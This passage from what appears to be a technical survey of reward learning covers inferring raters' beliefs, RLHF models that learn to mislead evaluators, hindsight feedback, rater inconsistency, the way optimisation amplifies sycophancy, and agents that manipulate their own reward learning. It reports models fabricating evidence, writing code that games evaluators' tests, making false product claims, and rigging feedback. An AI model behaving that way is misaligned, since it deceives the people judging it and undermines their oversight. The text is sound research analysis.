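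$$\tilde\gamma=\gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If the plan gives each of four actions a probability of 0.8, the robot gets 80% of the highest rating. If one of those probabilities is 0.1 instead, it gets 48%. The algorithm starts from a prior distribution over rewards and another over beliefs, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

Gong and Zhang first simulated raters who believed that a robot's "up" and "down" controls were swapped. GeReL's rewards were a distance of 12.2 from the true ones. A version that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct had a distance of 26.7 and converged in the opposite direction from the true rewards.

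They then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee and may use an umbrella in the rain, which makes it more likely to spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a mobile robot that looked wheeled, with 12 valid responses in each group. Before watching, the humanoid group thought a spill more likely than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the experimenters had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL recovered this difference from the ratings, while the version that doesn't infer beliefs inferred the opposite. The groups were small, and the only check on the inferred preferences was one question about getting wet.

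GeReL assumes that people plan well given what they believe, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't rule it out. But Gong and Zhang acknowledge that many combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, and that adding unknown beliefs makes this worse. Which combination GeReL infers therefore depends on its priors. Even knowing the beliefs perfectly would not always be enough to recover the reward, as Skalse and Abate's slippery-floor example shows.

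A larger experiment tested the premise that beliefs about dynamics change people's feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people to help plan a route past cliffs for a character called Elfie. Everyone had the same goal, but a random half read that the ground was stable and the rest read that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they couldn't check what they had read.

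People who read that the ground was stable gave feedback that favoured shorter routes along the cliffs. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate cause. In this one, the change in how risky people thought the edge was accounted for a shift in feedback of 0.59 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.33 on icy ones. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs didn't explain. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections of a route and interventions to stop it, so switching between them is unlikely to remove the problem. However, the instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings, and the study didn't test whether watching the character slip would have corrected people's beliefs.

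### More convincing, but no more correct

Evaluators of language models face a similar problem when checking an answer takes longer than reading it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approximations of human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

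In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The reading models were trained with one of two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of such arguments and the other to general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

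The models' correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes. The last column covers questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
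| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models' outputs. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

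A later analysis raises serious doubts about whether ordinary RLHF would do the same. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the reading models were given only the beginning of each story during training. For about 87% of the questions, that part did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models were given none of the story. Since the policy usually lacked the information to identify the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right, training could improve only how the argument sounded.

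Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. However, they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would have been more convincing. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but did not retrain those models.

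In a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team defended leaving out the story as a deliberate way to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, and it fits Lang and colleagues' model, in which the rater sees the argument but not the facts. But the original paper didn't mention the restriction and presented the training as standard practice. The experiments show what can happen when the reward carries almost no information about correctness, but not how much information it must carry before a model gains more from being right than from sounding right.

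### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can also change what raters see. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects feedback only after the rater has seen what an answer led to. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and a shopping assistant falsely says that one model has it. The customer will rate the conversation highly if asked straight away, but poorly if asked after finding out what they bought.

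Waiting for real consequences is slow and can harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model plays a customer who reads the assistant's advice and decides what to buy. The same model or another one works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the evaluator then compares the whole experience with an alternative. The simulation must not take the assistant's claims as facts. A false claim can then change what the customer buys but not how the purchase turns out, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong about the products.

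They trained assistants on comparisons from a simulated evaluator and then tested them with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person chose a product or bought nothing, rated the assistant, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

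| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two assistants, even though customers of the first would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

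These scenarios suit the method because each has one clear requirement that the simulation can check against a table of product features. Liang and colleagues expect that tasks whose consequences unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Even with hindsight, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they could not use their second rating to penalise an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. The assistant can't exploit the simulation's errors by making false claims, but those errors still affect what it learns to recommend. If the simulation wrongly predicts that cheap televisions last as long as expensive ones, evaluators will reward the assistant for recommending the cheap ones.

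## Biases measured in preference data, and what optimisation does to them

Raters can prefer the worse of two answers even when they know everything relevant about both, including the consequences. To show that this happens, researchers have to rule out good reasons for the preference. Even a modest bias in the labels matters, because training a policy on them can turn an occasional fault into the policy's usual behaviour.

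### Agreement, length and tone

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to affirm a user's view even when the view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it partly to the raters. It cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The control for truthfulness matters because users are often right, so raters could prefer responses that agree with them simply because those responses are correct. The data are observational, so an unmeasured quality that often accompanies agreement, such as warmth, could still explain part of the effect.

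The effects of length, formatting and confident tone are hard to separate from the effect of quality. A longer answer may win because it contains more information, and a confident one may come from a model that knows the subject. The win rate of longer answers therefore doesn't measure bias. To measure it, a study has to vary the style while keeping the content fixed, or estimate both effects together, as methods that correct for length and style try to do. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence on assertive answers that is stronger than a raw win rate, because assertiveness won at the expense of factual accuracy.

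### Ratings from people without a settled opinion

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different preference.

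In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in two public datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated answers from language models, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a text-similarity measure to find pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points.

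| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between the two ratings | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If only a fifth of the pairs differ by 15 points or more, those pairs must differ by at least 58 points on average to bring the overall average up to 23.7. But 44 of those pairs have the same prompt, answer and model, and these differ by only 35 points on average.

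Among the exact repeats, one annotator rated a model's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the latter concerned a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person rated 87 and then 54. They attribute four other cases to measurement failures, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also depends on their own judgement of which content people can have an opinion about.

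In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harm of seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half. If inconsistent annotators made only random errors, removing them would leave the average rating about the same. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

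The effect on the labels is demonstrated, but its cause is less clear. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the upper limit of the scale could produce part of the pattern. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts, particularly when few people rated each prompt. Consistent annotators are also not necessarily correct, since a rater who always prefers flattery would pass every consistency test.

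Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't fix it by recruiting different kinds of people. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The likely effect depends on what people do when they have no opinion. If they choose at random, inferred reward gaps shrink, as with the raters who pressed a random button one time in ten. If they share a habit, such as choosing the friendlier answer, the reward model learns that habit.

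### A proposed effect of working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stress and fatigue could also shift what raters reward. They offer testable predictions and an audit plan, but no data of their own showing the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Workers might still be affected by that strain when they later compare answers, or the comparisons might themselves be distressing.

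The proposed mechanism is easy to express in the Bradley–Terry model. Let $r(x,y\mid s)$ be the reward that a rater in state $s$ implicitly gives to an answer. The labels then reflect an average over states:

$$\bar P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose rested raters correctly rate the blunt answer 1 higher than the flattering one, while exhausted raters add 2 to the flattering one. If half the labels come from each group, each answer wins half the comparisons, and the reward model learns that they are equally good. This happens even if each rater's exhaustion is independent of everyone else's, because exhaustion always favours the flattering answer. If a deadline exhausts everyone at once, the errors are also correlated, so the labels provide less information than the same number of independent labels would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk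 therefore want audits to examine annotation conditions, which standard datasets rarely record.

### How optimisation amplifies a bias

Once the reward model has absorbed a bias, the policy can display it more often than the raters did. To see why, take a fixed prompt and the formula for the KL-penalised policy,

$$\pi_\tau(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

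$$r(y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\tau\log Z.$$

If we substitute this into the training objective, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tau\log Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\tau$. So $\pi_\tau$ is the best policy for the objective.

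Let $\lambda=1/\tau$ measure how hard we optimise. Raising $\lambda$ slightly increases the probability of answers whose learned reward is above the policy's current average and reduces that of the others. True reward rises if the answers that gain probability also have above-average true reward. Exactly,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[R^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\tau}\big(R^*,r\big).$$

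True reward falls whenever it covaries negatively with learned reward among the answers the policy currently gives. The same formula with $r$ in place of $R^*$ gives the variance of $r$, which is never negative. Learned reward therefore keeps rising, so a developer who tracks only learned reward sees steady progress even when true reward is falling.

In the earlier business plan example, the reference policy gives the blunt, correct answer A 90% of the time and the flattering, wrong answer B 10% of the time. The learned rewards are 1 for A and 2 for B, while the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B.

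| | Share of B | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| $\tau=1$ | 23% | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 45% | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| $\tau=0.2$ | 94% | 1.94 | 0.06 |

The raters chose B in 73% of comparisons, but the last policy gives it 94% of the time. Each increase of 1 in $1/\tau$ multiplies the odds of B by $e\approx2.7$, so B's share keeps rising as $\tau$ falls and does not level off at the raters' 73%. A reference policy that rarely flatters offers some protection. If B starts at 1%, its share is only 3% at $\tau=1$ but reaches 60% at $\tau=0.2$.

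The covariance can also change sign during optimisation. Suppose the reference policy gives a useless answer 60% of the time, with a true and learned reward of 0. It gives a good answer 39% of the time, with a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 2. The remaining 1% is a flattering, wrong answer with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 3. Average true reward equals the share of good answers:

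| | Good answer | Flattering answer | Average learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 39% | 1% | 0.81 |
| $\tau=1$ | 78% | 5% | 1.73 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 82% | 16% | 2.11 |
| $\tau=0.2$ | 21% | 79% | 2.79 |

Optimisation at first replaces useless answers with good ones, but once few useless answers remain, it mostly replaces good answers with flattering ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Gao and colleagues, who studied this kind of over-optimisation in RLHF and derived scaling laws for it.

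Best-of-$N$ sampling, another way to use a reward model, draws $N$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the business-plan example, the user gets B unless all $N$ draws are A, so B's share is $1-0.9^N$, which is 34% with four draws and 81% with sixteen. These shares would be the same if B's learned reward exceeded A's by only 0.001, because best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking. Under a KL penalty, a bias that small would have almost no effect unless $\tau$ were also very small.

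### From raters' agreement bias to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. Their bias statistic takes an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ from the reference policy and averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

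$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, $B(x)$ equals the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones. When $B(x)$ is positive, light optimisation makes the policy agree more often. In the business-plan example, $B(x)$ is 1.

Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be absurd. The agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, yet $B(x)$ is about −0.1, because the near-certain loss in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow wins in the other nine. The win rate could therefore suggest that a reward model is sycophantic when it is not.

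Real raters don't follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If all the actual and fitted choice probabilities for these pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the model's average error on them is $\varepsilon$, the learned reward favours agreement whenever

$$B(x)>\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With an average error of two percentage points and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.22. Some margin like this is necessary, because in one constructed example $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction.

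These results predict the effect of light optimisation. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can make a behaviour more common even if its average score is low. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers correct the user, each with a learned reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and one in twenty of these scores 5 while the rest score 0. Agreement then averages only 0.25, and light optimisation ($\tau=5$) slightly reduces the share of agreeing answers, to 47%. Stronger optimisation ($\tau=1$) raises it to 75%. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

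Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This rate was similar across the three models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

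They then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling from a separate model chose sycophantic answers more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, although this comparison can't separate the effect of the reward's bias towards agreement from everything else that changed in training.

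The best-of-$N$ result supports the amplification account, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters, because it measured reward models rather than people. The researchers also got the two sets of answers by telling a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that these instructions may have changed the style as well as the content, and they didn't control for length or positive tone. Some of the 30–40% may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging prose.

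Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Having someone else compare the answers would weaken this effect, but not a general preference for supportive answers.

They also derive a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. Standard RLHF produces it if we subtract a penalty from the learned reward of every agreeing answer:

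$$c(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\tau\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. In the business-plan example the penalty is 1 at every $\tau$. It lowers B's learned reward to 1, the same as A's, so the policy stays at 90% A and 10% B. True reward stays at 0.90, whereas subtracting the full flattery bonus of 2 would have let optimisation push it towards 1. The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse but leaves whatever was there before.

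Using the correction requires detecting both agreement and false beliefs during training. A detector can miss an answer that supports the user through selective framing, and the policy may learn to give answers that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling.

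It is unclear whether sycophantic training also damages a model's confidence estimates. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p=0.38$). The reward was also artificial, so the result is little evidence about the effects of training on human ratings.

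### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons like the ones it learned from. Optimisation then moves the policy towards answers that may have been rare in those tests. The result can be what Fluri and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), call an error–regret mismatch, where the reward model has a low average error but the policy trained on it has high regret. They prove that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, and similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

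For example, suppose that for one prompt, 9,999 in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 10. Its average error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.001, yet the optimised policy gives the bad answer 45% of the time at $\tau=1$ and almost always at $\tau=0.5$.

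We can calculate how small the average error would have to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the reference policy's answers, and suppose every answer has a probability of at least $p$ under that policy. If the learner picks a worse answer over the best one, its errors on these two answers must add up to at least the true reward it loses. Each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least $p$, so

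$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

With $p=1/10{,}000$, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001. A language model can write a vast number of answers, nearly all of them far less likely than 1 in 10,000, so no practical test of a reward model can guarantee regret that low.

A strong enough KL penalty gives a more useful one. If the learned rewards for a prompt span a range of $L$, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{L/\tau}$. The policy's true reward therefore can't fall below that of the reference policy by more than

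$$\big(1+e^{L/\tau}\big)\,\varepsilon.$$

In the example, $L=9$, so the loss is at most 0.007 at $\tau=5$. At $\tau=1$ the bound is 8.1, which is useless when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even at $\tau=5$, the bound guarantees only that training won't do much harm, and the policy may still be far from the best one. Pessimistic methods and quantilisation limit the damage in other ways.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error against the true reward, which tests on held-out comparisons can't measure if the new labels share the raters' bias.

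Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, identifies a case where no penalty is too weak. If the learned reward equals true quality, optimisation shifts the whole distribution of answers towards higher quality at every $\tau$. He then considers a learned reward of the form

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is a feature that raters reward for no good reason, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It follows from his formula for the resulting policy that if $s$ is statistically independent of $q$ among the reference policy's answers, optimisation still raises quality, just as it would with the reward $\alpha q$ alone. Raters' liking for a particular font might satisfy this condition. Flattery probably doesn't, because praising a bad plan usually means leaving out what is wrong with it.

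### When the policy can influence its own feedback

So far the reward model has stayed fixed while the policy trained on it. If the reward model keeps learning while the policy acts, the policy may also be able to change the feedback. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask what conditions the learning process must meet to prevent this.

In the main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. An agent that maximises its eventual reward will ask the mother, but it learns nothing from her answer because it already knew what she would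 say.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $\bar R_h$ the average of the possible reward functions after that history, weighted by the probabilities the learning process gives them. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R_h$$

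is the same for every policy $\pi$, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. An agent with an unriggable process can expect to learn something from a question, but it can't expect the answer to favour a particular goal because of how it chose to ask.

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might adopt. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an informal essay on the same condition, uses "biased" to mean riggable. A commenter on the essay imagines an agent that can give a person heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward of 5 for giving and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a reward of −1 for giving and 1 for asking. Asking is better by 2 under both reward functions. But the agent gives the drug, because giving earns 5 under the reward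 function it leads to, while asking earns only 1.

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the final reward favours white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

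The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The correct reward must depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$ that the agent's actions can't change, and the agent's observations may serve only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess example shows that the reverse can fail. In the example of the child, the category depends on what the parents would say:

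| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process |
| --- | --- |
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents in the second row disagree, the correct career depends on which parent the child asks, not on any fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For instance, the correct goal could be defined as whatever the mother would say if asked, even if the child asks the father. The father's answer would then matter only as evidence about hers.

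The commenter on the heroin example suggests a simpler remedy, in which the agent chooses each action using its current reward estimate and updates the estimate only afterwards. Ordinary RLHF works roughly like this. The reward model doesn't change while the policy trains on it, so the policy gains nothing by altering future labels. The essayist replies that the estimate still depends on the agent's earlier actions. When developers collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, those answers determine what raters see and may affect what they believe, as with the software agent that learned to hide its errors.

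Armstrong's uninfluenceability condition stops the policy from influencing its feedback, but it doesn't make the feedback correct. If raters like flattery regardless of what the policy does, a process that defines the reward by their unprompted choices meets the condition. The policy will still learn to praise a bad business plan.

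## Estimating the bias together with the reward

If a learner knew how much raters overvalue flattery, it could subtract that amount from the reward, but the labels alone give only the sum of the flattery bonus and the true difference between two answers. Some other biases are easier to find because they lead to behaviour that an unbiased person wouldn't show under any plausible reward. A learner that includes such a bias in its feedback model can sometimes estimate the bias and the reward from the same data.

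### Alice and the donut store

Many people would take 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow, but would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the 100. A fixed discount factor can't produce this reversal, because a 30-day delay shrinks both amounts in the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k=1$ and one step per day, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, but if both are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4.

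Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer what a person wants together with the person's impatience and beliefs. They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational but discount rewards hyperbolically and may have false beliefs about the world. The learner starts with a uniform prior over the rewards, the beliefs, the discount rate $k$ and the amount of noise in the person's choices, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act.

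In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch. One branch of a donut store is close to her starting point, and a second branch is on the way to a vegetarian cafe. Alice walks towards the cafe but goes into the second donut store when she reaches it. An unbiased person who knew the area would have gone to the closer branch for a donut or kept walking to the cafe.

Hyperbolic discounting explains the route, and we can work out what it implies about her preferences. Suppose $k=1$ and a donut is worth 10 to her. The first branch is three steps from the start and the cafe is six. After three steps towards the cafe, she is one step from the second branch and three from the cafe. If the cafe is worth $U$:

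| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the cafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | $U/7$ |
| Beside the second branch | 10/2 = 5 | $U/4$ |

She sets out for the cafe only if $U$ is above 17.5 and gives in to the donut only if $U$ is below 20, so she values the cafe nearly twice as much as the donut she ate. The distances are invented, and Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant a delayed reward, such as how she feels afterwards. Their algorithm infers something similar: either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she slightly prefers the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation.

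Some people foresee that they will be tempted. Beth has similar preferences to Alice but takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the second donut store. Evans and colleagues call Beth sophisticated and Alice naive, because Alice plans as if her later self will share her present view. The longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If Beth might not have known that, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed. The algorithm then keeps both explanations, that she was avoiding the donuts and that she wanted noodles, and its estimate of how much she likes noodles depends on how likely she was to think the shop was open.

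In a third example, someone chooses the donut store in two episodes out of three and the cafe in the other. A learner without a model of temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because that trip took the route that avoids temptation. This probability rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

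Nobody knows the true preferences of an invented diner, so Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show much. In another experiment, 120 people saw two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, then judged explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Without those two episodes, people favoured explanations based on false beliefs or a simple preference for one branch over the other, and so did the algorithm.

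The method works only if its list of candidate biases includes the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

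Even when it models the right bias, the method relies on a judgement about which of Alice's preferences count. It treats the undiscounted reward as what she really wants and her attraction to a nearby donut as a mistake. Most people would probably agree, but the modeller supplies that judgement, and nothing in Alice's route supports it. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption.

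A bias can also fade while the learner is watching, because the person is still finding out what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two versions of this problem. In one, the person's average regret per step falls towards zero, and in the other, their behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational expert. The paper proves guarantees for some preference-learning algorithms in these settings and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

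### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows the bias exactly.

They generate biases by changing the Bellman equation, which a rational planner uses to work out the value $V$ of each state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

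Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way.

| Part that changes | Resulting bias |
| --- | --- |
| The maximum over actions | Random mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model |
| The transition probabilities $P$ | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| The reward $r$ | Stronger reactions to losses than to gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring mainly about the best moment |
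| The discount factor $\gamma$, or how far ahead the person plans | Short-sightedness |

The first test used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. A simulated person acted, and a learner that knew the person's exact bias updated its beliefs about the reward. With 30 observed actions, every bias except the distorted reaction to gains and losses had at least one setting where the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person. Many other settings, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse, so the test does not show that biases usually help.

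A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about the reward than a rational person's, because a rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a grid world from the paper, a large reward lies beyond a detour, and a nearby square is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person makes the detour in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so we can infer its value from their behaviour.

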